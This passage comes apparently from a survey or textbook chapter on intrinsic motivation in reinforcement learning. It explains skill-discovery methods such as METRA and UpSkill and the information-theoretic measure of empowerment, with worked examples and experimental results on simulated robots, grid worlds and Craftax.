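Suppose the ant stands still and bends one knee by 10, 11, 12 or 13 degrees, depending on the label. If the discriminator can distinguish these angles, it identifies the label every time and the ant earns the full 2 bits. Running north, south, east or west depending on the label would also earn 2 bits, so the reward doesn't favour running, which is harder to learn. The discriminator's predictions are also poor in unfamiliar places, which lowers the reward for going there.

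Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference is enough to recognize a skill, and they relied on random actions to push the skills apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that the problem is mutual information itself, which depends on how reliably one can tell outcomes apart, not on how far apart they are. Multiplying every distance between outcomes by ten would leave mutual information unchanged.

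METRA replaces it with a Wasserstein distance, which does take distance into account. One can picture a probability distribution as a heap of sand. The Wasserstein distance between two heaps is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. Park and colleagues compare the distribution of states and labels as they occur together with the one that would result if the labels had no influence. After some simplification, this leads to a short reward,

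r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The label z is now usually a direction, and φ is a network that places each state on a map with a few dimensions. The reward is how far a step moves the agent across the map in the direction z. If a step changes the map position by (0.8, 0.6), the reward is 0.8 under the label (1, 0) and 0.6 under the label (0, 1).

Unlike RIDE, METRA doesn't need a visit count to stop the agent from moving back and forth, because the return trip earns −0.8. The rewards over an episode add up to the distance between start and finish in the chosen direction.

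The map needs a scale, or φ could raise the reward just by stretching it. METRA requires that

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

for any two states one step apart. Two states can then be no farther apart on the map than the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. The ant can bend its knee from one extreme to the other in a few steps, so all its knee angles must lie within a few units. Opposite ends of a field may be hundreds of steps apart, and the map can place them hundreds of units apart. If the map has only two dimensions, φ therefore does best to use them for the ant's location. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by the directions in which it varies most.

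They tested METRA on an ant and a half-cheetah that received joint measurements, and on a quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen that received only 64 × 64 colour images. The ant and the humanoid had two-dimensional skill labels, the quadruped had four-dimensional ones, the half-cheetah had 16 separate skills and the kitchen arm had 24. Of the 11 methods whose behaviour they compared, only METRA discovered ways of moving around for both the quadruped and the humanoid. DIAYN covered little ground. Methods that seek out new states did poorly even with the ant, because there are always new joint positions for it to try. An earlier method that rewarded ordinary distance between states worked with joint measurements but not with images, where it had to compare pixels.

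The designers again had some influence on what counted as a difference. They coloured the floor so that the quadruped and humanoid could see where they were. On a plain floor, the images might have shown little besides posture.

The map also lets the agent reach a chosen state g without further training, by using the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) as its label. This relies on distances being about the same both ways. If stepping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes a hundred, the map has to place the top and bottom within one unit of each other, and the agent gains almost nothing from learning to climb.

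### Whether METRA still maximises mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the explanation for METRA's success in *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning). They first note that METRA's limit on step length should, in theory, apply to every pair of neighbouring states. In practice, METRA uses a single penalty weight for all pairs, so it limits only the *average* squared length of a step to 1. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, the average over 10,000 steps was 0.9884, but individual values varied widely and some were above 1. The map therefore doesn't strictly respect the number of steps between states.

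They then consider a discriminator that uses the same map. If Δ stands for φ(s′) − φ(s), the mutual information between the label and a step is at least

E[Δ · z] − E[log E_z′ exp(Δ · z′)],

where z′ is a label drawn at random. The left-hand term is METRA's reward. The right-hand term is a penalty for steps that would also fit other labels. Machine-learning researchers call this a *contrastive* objective, because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes random pairs apart.

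When Δ is small and labels are directions in d dimensions, the penalty is approximately ‖Δ‖²/(2d). For a step of length 1 on a two-dimensional map, the exact penalty is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. METRA also penalises the average of ‖Δ‖², so training its map approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information. Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's objective for training the map with the contrastive one, and the ant covered just as much ground.

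METRA, however, rewards the policy with Δ · z alone, without the penalty. When Zheng and colleagues added the penalty to this reward, so that the policy maximised the bound on mutual information directly, it failed to discover skills. They describe METRA's original objective for the policy as mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

This supports their claim that mutual information can explain how the map forms, but also Park and colleagues' objection to using it as the reward for behaviour. The form of the discriminator also matters a great deal. Results collapsed when Zheng and colleagues replaced Δ · z with a more general network or with other measures of similarity. Both explanations support rewarding the agent for continuing to move in one direction on a learned map.

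Their own method, contrastive successor features, trains the map with the contrastive objective and the policy with Δ · z. It is named after a network that predicts the total future movement on the map, with later steps counting for less. If the network predicts (30, 5) after an action, that action is worth 30 under the label (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1), so one prediction gives the value for both labels. The method has fewer parts to tune than METRA and did about as well in ten runs on each of METRA's five environments and one more with a robot arm. Zheng and colleagues leave open how well it would work with many objects, chance events or a limited view.

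Work from 2026 has kept the same form. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups GenDa, a new method from Park and colleagues, with METRA and contrastive successor features. All three use the information that a single step carries about the label and score it with a product of map features and the label.

### Steering and enlarging the set of skills

An agent that tries to go as far as possible in every direction will also go into places where people don't want it. COLLIE, a method that Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, describe, has a person label short stretches of behaviour as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). It then multiplies METRA's reward by a weight,

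r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

To find w(s), COLLIE measures how far the state is on the map from the nearest bad, neutral and good examples. It scores these examples 0, 1 and 2 respectively and averages the scores, with closer examples counting more. If the nearest good state is at distance 0, the nearest neutral one at 2 and the nearest bad one at 3, the weight is 1.80. If the good and bad distances are swapped, the weight is 0.20, so the same movement earns a ninth as much.

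A robot lying on its side may have almost the same coordinates as one standing in the same place, so coordinates alone may not show which states should share a label. METRA's map is based on time instead, and states that follow one another should usually get the same label. A few labels can therefore cover many similar states. COLLIE collects more labels where the agent's behaviour is least like anything a person has already judged.

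Luan and colleagues report that the skills stayed diverse while avoiding hazards, both in tasks with joint measurements and in tasks with images. However, because the weight is never negative, crossing a dangerous area in the right direction still earns a small reward, and an agent might cross one to reach a good area on the other side. COLLIE's reward also depends on what a person wants, so it is no longer purely intrinsic.

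In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) use symmetry to carry each skill over to equivalent situations. An ant that has learned to walk north on a flat floor shouldn't have to learn to walk east from scratch. They prove that if rotation leaves the physics, the starting states, the labels and the measure of distance unchanged, at least one optimal policy has the same symmetry, meaning that rotating both the situation and the label rotates the action. The search can therefore consider only policies with this property and still find an optimum.

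Their method builds the symmetry into the map and approximates all possible rotations with a fixed number of equal turns. The agent can reuse a skill in a new direction by rotating the skill's label. In tests on walking robots, the method covered more ground than a strong method of METRA's type and learned later tasks more efficiently. The guarantee holds only if the environment has the assumed symmetry, so a slope or a wall on one side of the field would break it.

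### Matching skills to kinds of goal

A good set of recognisable skills should let an observer work out what the agent is doing, but the reason it should also help the agent do what someone asks is less obvious. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* that reaching goals and learning skills are both forms of control. An agent is good at reaching goals if changing the goal changes what happens next, and it has a good set of skills if changing the skill label has the same effect.

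They find that researchers use "reaching a goal" in three ways that can call for different behaviour:

| Kind of goal | When the agent earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Persistent goal | At every visit, with later visits counting for less |
| Exact timing | Only if it is at the goal at step K |
| Opportunity window | The first time it reaches the goal, if this happens by step K |

Suppose the goal is across a river. The agent can jump, which takes one step but rarely works, or use a bridge, which takes ten steps but is reliable. If the agent must arrive within five steps, only the jump can succeed. If the goal stays in place and the agent earns a reward for each visit, the bridge may well be better. If the agent must be at the goal at an exact time, arriving early is useless unless it can stay there or come back at the right moment. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that in some environments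 the best policy is different for each of these three kinds of goal.

They also prove that each kind of goal has a matching version of the skill-discovery objective, with bounds that link the diversity of the skills to how much control they can give over goals of that kind. The versions differ in what the label should reveal. In Variational Intrinsic Control, for example, it should reveal the final state, while in other methods it should reveal all the states visited or the whole path. No single version is best for every kind of goal, so a designer who knows what kind of goals will come later should choose the version that matches them.

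The results assume a finite number of states and skills and a fixed rule for choosing a skill for each goal. Most also assume that every state is equally likely to be the goal. The results explain why discovered skills can help with goals, and a later section covers how much the skills help in practice.

### Making a language model's answers differ

A program that makes several attempts at a problem gains little if all the attempts are the same. If a language model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, five independent attempts would include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92), while five identical attempts would succeed only 40% of the time. Training a model to get its first answer right tends to make its attempts more alike.

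*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies skill discovery to this problem. It adds a strategy label from 1 to 5 to the start of the prompt and rewards the model for answers that depend on the label. Unlike a robot, a language model can calculate how likely it was to write each token (a word or part of a word) under every label, so UpSkill doesn't need a separate discriminator. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current label to its average probability under all five. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under label 1 and 0.1 under each of the others, the average is 0.2 and the reward under label 1 is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

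The sum over an answer is a rough estimate of mutual information. Five labels carry at most 2.32 bits, but the reward weights the labels equally at every token, even after the beginning of the answer has revealed the label. A long answer can therefore score far more than 2.32 bits by being distinctive repeatedly.

Shah and colleagues first trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle, in which it had to combine two of three given digits to make the third. Rewarded only for correct answers, the model solved 79.3% of the puzzles on the first try and no more within five. With the extra reward, it solved only 39.0% on the first try but 89.7% within five. It had come to favour different operations, such as addition or multiplication, under different labels.

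They then trained larger models on 2,000 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the change in the share of problems solved within five tries, compared with the original model.

| What the training rewarded | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +3.8% | +2.8% |
| Correct answers and distinct labels | +7.0% | +3.6% |
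| Distinct labels only | +5.2% | +0.8% |
| Distinct labels only, with a penalty for straying from the original model | +4.0% | +2.4% |

First-try accuracy did not fall this time, perhaps because a word problem, unlike the puzzle, often has several ways to reach the same answer. The third row is the most surprising, since Qwen improved without feedback on which answers were right. Shah and colleagues report only the runs where training went well, which probably makes the method look more dependable than it is.

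The gains did not extend to every model or task. A smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and already heavily trained on reasoning, improved by 5.2% with a reward for correct answers but got 9.8% worse when the reward for distinct labels was added. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems the models had not trained on, UpSkill brought no general benefit, and the Llama model did substantially worse than before training. Using more than five labels did not help.

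Shah and colleagues prove that a large gain from several tries requires high mutual information between label and answer. To show that mutual information also guarantees a gain, they have to assume that answers that differ more in their text also differ in their chance of being right. A model could break this assumption by writing the same wrong solution in five styles, much as an ant might bend its knee by one more degree. They tried a reward based on the meaning of the answers instead of the exact tokens, but it did not improve results significantly.

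## Empowerment as a measure of control

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do from its current state, whether or not it does any of it, while skill discovery rewards the agent for what its skills do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) quantified this preference for open options in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They drew inspiration partly from the board game Othello, in which players benefit from seeking positions that give them many possible moves. Counting moves is generally not enough, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perception has no control. The researchers therefore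 treated the agent's actions as a message sent and its later perception as the message received, and measured how much information could pass from one to the other.

### Channel capacity

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, possibly with errors. The mutual information between input and output depends partly on how often the sender uses each input. For example, the robot arm can strike any of its four drum pads, each with a different pitch. If it strikes all four equally often, the sound carries 2 bits about the choice of pad. If it strikes only pad 1, the sound carries no information, even though the other pads still work.

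*Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any mixture of inputs can achieve. It is 2 bits for the four working pads, however often the arm strikes each one. If pads 3 and 4 sound alike, striking all four equally often gives only 1.5 bits. If the arm instead strikes pads 1 and 2 a third of the time each, and either of the others for the remaining third, the three sounds are equally likely and the mutual information reaches the capacity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

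Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later perception:

empowerment(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s).

Here A₁, …, Aₙ is a sequence of n actions that starts in state s, and Sₙ is what the agent perceives after the last action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose a sequence.

Only effects that the agent can perceive count toward its empowerment. A companion paper from the same year, *Empowerment* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

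### Counting cells on a grid

Empowerment is easy to calculate if every sequence of actions has one definite result. Knowing the sequence then removes all uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty that existed before the sequence was known. That uncertainty is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment, the maximum mutual information, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states.

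Suppose an agent on a five-by-five grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is. From the centre, it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. From a corner, two of the four moves run into walls, so it can reach only three cells, which gives 1.58 bits.

| Steps | Cells reachable from the centre | Bits | Cells reachable from a corner | Bits |
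|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

The 25 possible two-step sequences from the centre lead to only 13 cells, because some sequences end in the same place. Going left and then right, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. An agent that picked among all 25 at random would end at the centre a fifth of the time and transmit only 3.54 bits. It would transmit the full 3.70 bits if it used one sequence per cell and chose these equally often.

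Klyubin and colleagues used the same formula to calculate empowerment on an infinite grid with and without a box. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells in five steps and had 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere. A fixed box blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and perceive its position, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

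### Unreliable options and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Unreliable options count for less. Suppose a lever sends a trolley left or right, but 10% of the time the trolley goes the other way. After seeing where the trolley went, the remaining uncertainty about the lever is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the two-way choice carries only about 0.53 bits. If the trolley goes the other way half the time, the choice carries 0 bits.

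A few reliable options can give an agent more empowerment than many unreliable ones. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) compare a state with two options that always work and a state with three options that each reach their target 77% of the time and otherwise land on one of the other two targets. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment, and the second has about 0.57 bits.

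Using all the options equally often is best in these examples, but usually not when the noise is uneven. The standard way to find the best mixture is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It starts by giving every action the same probability and calculates the average distribution of outcomes. For each action, it then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence d of the action's own outcome distribution from that average. It multiplies each action's probability by 2^d and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which makes actions with distinctive outcomes more likely. It then repeats these steps with the new probabilities.

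Suppose a door is stuck, so pushing opens it half the time and waiting always leaves it shut. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, the door opens a quarter of the time. Waiting has a divergence of 0.415 bits and pushing 0.208, and their average, 0.311, is the first estimate of the capacity. The update raises the probability of waiting from 0.5 to 0.536. The algorithm settles on waiting 60% of the time and pushing 40%. Both actions then have a divergence of 0.322 bits, which is the capacity.

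Ji and colleagues use the same numbers to show a weakness of skill discovery with a small set of labels. An agent that picks each of two labels equally often, as DIAYN would, can transmit at most 0.311 bits in this example. They prove that a continuous label, such as a direction, avoids this loss, because the policy can assign 60% of the directions to waiting and 40% to pushing.

The algorithm needs a table with the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps but almost 10 million of ten steps, and the agent has to repeat the calculation for each state. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add that the agent must know the true transition probabilities and sum over all possible states, which is infeasible if the states are camera images.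 Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their endpoints. The next section covers later methods, which estimate empowerment with neural networks.

### What an agent could do and what its skills do

Researchers use "empowerment" for two quantities. *Potential empowerment* is the capacity defined above, the most information an agent could send into its own future from a given state. *Effective empowerment* is the information the agent actually sends from that state using a particular set of skills. Philippe Capdepuy distinguished the two in a 2011 thesis, but Ji and colleagues observe that modern work often doesn't.

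They illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain peak, where eight trails lead down to eight different villages. The hiker has 3 bits of potential empowerment there. If the hiker has learned to follow only two of the trails and picks them equally often, the effective empowerment of those skills is 1 bit, but the potential empowerment of the peak is still 3 bits.

The two quantities also lead to different behaviour when maximised. A hiker rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because taking any trail down means giving up the other villages. A hiker rewarded for effective empowerment, which is what skill discovery maximises, learns to take a different trail for each skill label. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues describe potential empowerment as measuring how good a state is, and effective empowerment as measuring how good a set of policies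 is from that state.

The mixture of actions that achieves the maximum serves only to score the state, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) warns, and does not predict behaviour. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining that the agent's controller has been removed and only its body, the "empty shell", is being studied. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats empowerment as a property of the body and its environment, which any actual policy may fall short of.

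Gregor and colleagues objected to this reading because an option is no use to an agent that cannot learn to take it. They proposed that agents should seek states where they expect to have the most control after learning. This measure counts trails the hiker has yet to learn, but not ones the hiker could never learn to follow. It also makes empowerment harder to calculate, since the agent has to predict its own learning.

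### Fixed sequences and policies that react

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*: the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. A *closed-loop* version lets it react to what it observes along the way. Suppose a lamp lights up on the left or right at random, and a bell rings if the agent then presses the button on the same side. If the agent has to choose a button in advance, the bell rings half the time whichever it chooses, so it has 0 bits of control over the bell. If it can look at the lamp first, it can choose whether the bell rings, which gives it 1 bit of control.

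Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that the difference would be small in most situations. Gregor and colleagues built a grid world where it is large. A narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard, where only left and right moves are safe on one colour and only up and down moves are safe on the other. A wrong move traps the agent in a corner for a long time. Moves also fail at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on.

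Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. But an agent that observed its position as it moved learned to reach places throughout the square.

The closed-loop version needs a different formula because the agent's later actions depend partly on what has happened in the world. *Goal Revelation* uses *directed information*, which sums over steps how much the actions so far reveal about the next state once the earlier states are known. Ji and colleagues keep ordinary mutual information but replace the sequence of actions with a skill label, which stays fixed throughout while the policy it selects can react at every step.

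### How far ahead to look

The number of steps, or horizon, can change which states score highest. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a tiny room scores the same as one in an open field if the walls are at least one step away. A longer horizon takes more of the surroundings into account but may give every state the same score, as in the last row of the table above, where the agent can reach every cell from anywhere.

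An all-powerful agent has the same empowerment in every state, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Empowerment would also be the same in every state if the agent could sense every action it had taken, because every sequence of actions would have a distinct result. A designer therefore has to limit what the agent can do and perceive, and in 2013 Salge and colleagues had no general rule for choosing the limits.

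Ji and colleagues use a random horizon instead of a fixed one. The run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, and the outcome is the agent's state at that point. The distribution of these outcomes is the policy's *state occupancy*, which gives more weight to earlier steps. With γ = 0.5, most runs last one or two steps, while with γ = 0.95, the average run lasts about 20.

### Which states score high

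In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues also measured empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells. This was surprising because the calculation covers only ten steps, whereas the average distance depends on the whole maze. In 2008, Tom Anthony and others found a similar correlation in random networks and in a world with a box to push, but in the box world it did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Nobody had proved a general connection between empowerment and centrality.

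In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved one for a particular meaning of "central". Consider all the state occupancies that an agent could produce from state s by following different policies, and call this set P(s). Their theorem is

potential empowerment(s) = min_q max_{p ∈ P(s)} D_KL(p ‖ q).

Suppose an observer must guess the probability that the agent will be in each place, without knowing which policy it will follow. The error of a guess q is D_KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution the agent actually produces. The observer chooses the q with the smallest worst-case error over all the distributions the agent could produce. That error is the *information radius* of this set of distributions, and it equals the potential empowerment.

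In the hiker example, if we count only the village where the hiker ends up, the best guess gives each village a probability of 1/8. The divergence from this guess to any particular village is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the radius agrees with the count of options. If the hiker walks down to a fork where only two villages are still reachable, the radius shrinks to 1 bit.

The proof treats each reachable occupancy as a possible input to a channel, and uses the known result that a channel's capacity equals the radius of its set of outputs. The best guess is the average occupancy of the best set of skills. Every skill in that set is equally far from the average, just as waiting and pushing had equal divergences once the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm had finished. If a skill were a blend of two other reachable behaviours, one of them would be farther from the average than the radius allows, so the best skills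 are always at the corners of the set of reachable occupancies.

The "centre" in the theorem is a distribution, q, not the state s where the agent stands. The theorem shows that a highly empowered state gives access to widely different futures. Such a state may also be in the middle of a room, but that depends on the room.

Ji and colleagues also show that empowerment measures how much sooner an agent reaches a destination by committing to one skill. Suppose the hiker starts from the peak again and again and picks a trail at random each time. It takes eight walks on average to end up in a particular village. If the hiker always takes the right trail, it takes one. The saving is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3 bits. In general, if H is the expected number of runs until one ends at the destination,

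potential empowerment(s) = max E[log H(random skill each time) − log H(same skill each time)].

The average is over skills and the states where they end, and the maximum is over all sets of skills. The result is exact, but H counts complete runs from the same starting point, not steps along a path. The result also requires discrete states, because a run in continuous space has zero probability of ending at exactly a chosen point. For continuous spaces, Ji and colleagues prove a related result about an agent that switches skills during a single long run.

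### Keys and doorways

Ji and colleagues tested these ideas on small grids. They estimated each state's potential empowerment, then trained an agent with those values as its reward. Even a five-by-five grid with five actions can have up to 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) extreme policies, so they sampled some and ran Blahut–Arimoto on those. The estimates can therefore be too low but not too high. On an open five-by-five grid, the agent moved to the centre.

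They then added walls and a key at the top of a hallway. Without the key, the agent could not enter parts of the grid. It started at the bottom of the hallway, fetched the key, and returned to the middle of the grid. It had passed through the same cell on the way up, but with the key it could reach more places from there.

The experiments used eight-by-eight grids divided by a wall with a narrow opening. When the opening was in the middle of the wall, it scored highest with both short and long horizons. When the opening was in a corner, the middle of each room scored highest with a short horizon (γ = 0.5), and the opening scored highest with a long one (γ = 0.95). From a doorway, "go left" and "go right" quickly lead to different rooms. From the middle of a room, an agent heading for the other room spends its first steps in places it also visits when using its other skills. The evidence that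 doorways score high comes from these grids, since the hitting-time formula holds for every state and has no term specific to doorways.

The same paper connects empowerment to performance on later tasks, with serious limits that a later section covers.

### A position without practice

Potential empowerment measures how much control an agent's situation makes possible, not how skillfully the agent uses it. If a beginner and an expert with equally capable arms sit at the same drum kit, their potential empowerment is the same, because the measure is based on the best possible use of those arms. Practice would change the beginner's score only if it also changed the beginner's body or senses.

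Effective empowerment rises with practice, as more of the beginner's strokes produce the intended sound. But an agent rewarded for its current level of effective empowerment receives as much reward for skills it mastered long ago as for skills it has just learned. Rewarding improvement would require measuring how quickly effective empowerment rises, which would be a form of competence progress.

Potential empowerment is therefore closer to White's competence, which is a capacity, than to the drive he described. White's baby tires of the rattle, but an agent that stays at the centre of the open grid earns the same reward on the thousandth step as on the first, even though staying there affects nothing. Salge and colleagues accept this and recommend empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because it is designed to identify good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work, not to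 make the agent explore them. White set out to explain why a baby practises its grasp, but a baby who already has the hand and the rattle within reach would gain no potential empowerment from practising.

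## Training agents to seek states that give them control

Training an agent to seek empowerment involves two problems, one nested inside the other. The inner problem is to work out how much control a state offers, which means finding the best set of skills to use from there. The outer problem is to learn a policy that spends its time in the states that offer the most. With a discount factor γ, this policy maximises

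E[Σ γᵗ empowerment(sₜ)].

On a small grid, one can compute the empowerment of every state and then use those values as an ordinary reward. A walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to estimate empowerment with a neural network while it is still learning where to go. A bad estimate can then send the robot to places where it collects little of the data needed to correct that estimate.

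### Two early neural methods

In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende trained a network to infer which sequence of five actions had led from one image of a grid world to another. The network's inferences give a lower bound on empowerment, for the same reason that a discriminator gives one in skill discovery. In a world with two rooms, the empowerment estimates closely matched the exact values. The agent took whichever action led to the highest estimated empowerment. In a maze that was filling with lava, it walled off a corridor to protect itself. In another world, empowerment was highest near a key until the agent picked the key up, and then near the door that the key opened.

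The method was less reliable outside such small worlds. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) tried it on a pendulum. A pendulum has the most empowerment when upright, because gravity then helps it reach other positions. Neither this method nor a later variant balanced the pendulum consistently. Both have to train three networks that depend on one another: one proposes actions, one infers them from their results, and one controls the agent.

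Zhao and colleagues' method, LatentGCE, learns to encode states and action sequences so that the final state's code is roughly a matrix times the action code, plus Gaussian noise. Information theory provides an efficient way to calculate the capacity of such a channel, so no network has to search for the best mixture of actions. LatentGCE balanced the pendulum from images alone and kept a simulated hopper standing. But it needs data on a wide range of action sequences in the high-empowerment regions, which is harder to collect for more complex bodies. Both early methods also measure open-loop empowerment, which ignores the agent's ability to react along the way.

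### Skills Estimate Empowerment

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues described Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE) in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. The method solves the inner problem with skill discovery, which already works for complex bodies. SEE trains a seeking policy to look for empowered states and a skill policy to carry out skills from wherever the seeking policy stops.

Each episode has two stages. The seeking policy acts for 100 steps and brings the agent to a state s₀. SEE then draws a random skill label z, a direction in a space of 2 to 16 dimensions, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode.

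A classifier learns to recognise the label from s₀ and a later state s₊. It is based on contrastive successor features, but that method compares neighbouring states, while SEE picks s₊ a random number of steps later to capture longer-term effects. If Δ = φ(s₊) − φ(s₀) is the agent's movement on a learned map φ, the score for label z is

score(z) = z·Δ/τ − log E_z̃[exp(z̃·Δ/τ)],

where z̃ is a random label and τ is 0.1. This approximates log p(z | s₀, s₊) − log p(z), the usual reward in skill discovery.

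Suppose labels are directions in a plane and the agent moves by (0.5, 0) on the map. The first term is 5 under the label (1, 0) and 0 under (0, 1). The second term is 3.30 under both, and subtracting it gives scores of 1.70 and −3.30 nats. If the agent moves ten times as far, the first term under (1, 0) rises from 5 to 50, but the score rises only to 2.87.

The skill policy receives this score as its reward at every step. Let V(s₀, z) be the average score it can expect after starting label z in s₀, with nearer steps weighted more. Then

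E_z[V(s₀, z)] ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ potential empowerment(s₀).

The left-hand side is less than the middle if the classifier is imperfect, and the middle is less than the right-hand side if better skills exist. SEE averages V over eight random labels and uses the result as the seeking policy's reward.

A lower bound can rank states in the wrong order. If the hiker knows only two of the peak's eight trails, the estimate for the peak cannot exceed 1 bit. A mountain pass with four trails, all known to the hiker, could get an estimate of 2 bits and rank higher. However, SEE's reward is closer to White's drive than exact potential empowerment is, because practising a skill can raise the reward.

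Ji and colleagues made several changes to get SEE to work in practice. The second term of the score discourages exploration, so they leave it out for the first 30% of training and phase it in over the next 50%. In the robot experiments, they add noise to the states that the classifier receives, because otherwise the ant could again score highly while barely moving.

Ji and colleagues collect the classifier's data in two ways. In a video game, they copy the game at s₀ and run new skills from the copies, which matches the definition of empowerment but requires a simulator that allows copying. With the robots, they use pairs of states from anywhere in an episode, which gives the classifier more varied examples but breaks an assumption behind the bound. They acknowledge that their proof that training improves the bound does not strictly apply in practice, because it also requires a perfect classifier.

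### A ball, three cubes and a survival game

The first experiments placed a simulated ant and a ball in a closed arena, with the ant starting away from the centre. When all 42 variables describing the ant and ball counted towards empowerment, the seeking policy moved the ant to the middle and kept it there, and the skills sent it in different directions. In a version that Ji and colleagues call AntSoccer, only the ball's two coordinates counted. The seeking policy then moved the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick and dribble the ball in different directions.

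In BuilderBench, a robot gripper worked in a small play area with three cubes in a corner, and only the cubes' positions counted. The gripper moved behind the cubes and stayed there, and its skills then knocked them in different directions. Ji and colleagues trained five agents in each setting, for 500 million steps with the ant and 100 million with the gripper.

Ji and colleagues ran the two early methods in the same settings. When all variables counted, the ant barely moved. In AntSoccer it did not reliably reach the ball, and in BuilderBench the gripper disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. But neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to write their own versions. Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method failed to identify the middle of a box as the best place for a ball, a simple test that the method had passed in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.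 The comparison may therefore make that method look worse than it is.

The hardest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, a game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights off enemies. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter with 22 achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, the player needs a table and a wooden pickaxe before making a stone pickaxe. SEE received no reward for achievements. Only the 12 numbers that record the agent's materials and tools counted towards empowerment.

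After a billion steps, SEE's agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per run, counting both stages of the episode. The best earlier result for exploration without a task reward was about 5.5, from C-TeC, which Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. C-TeC rewards an agent for being in situations whose future is hard to predict, while SEE rewards it for being able to choose among futures. Ji and colleagues say both methods had the same amount of training, but their count leaves out the copied games, which add 0.9 simulated steps for every counted step.

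*Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) reports that a standard agent rewarded for achievements could unlock all of them except collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie, making an iron pickaxe and making an iron sword.

In one SEE episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept or defeated an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe the seeking policy as accumulating power and the skills as spending it.

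The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. This makes sense because a dead agent has no options, but a wish to survive would not explain the tools. When Ji and colleagues rewarded an agent only for staying alive, it learned survival skills and no complex crafting. (A later section discusses what such behaviour could mean for others.)

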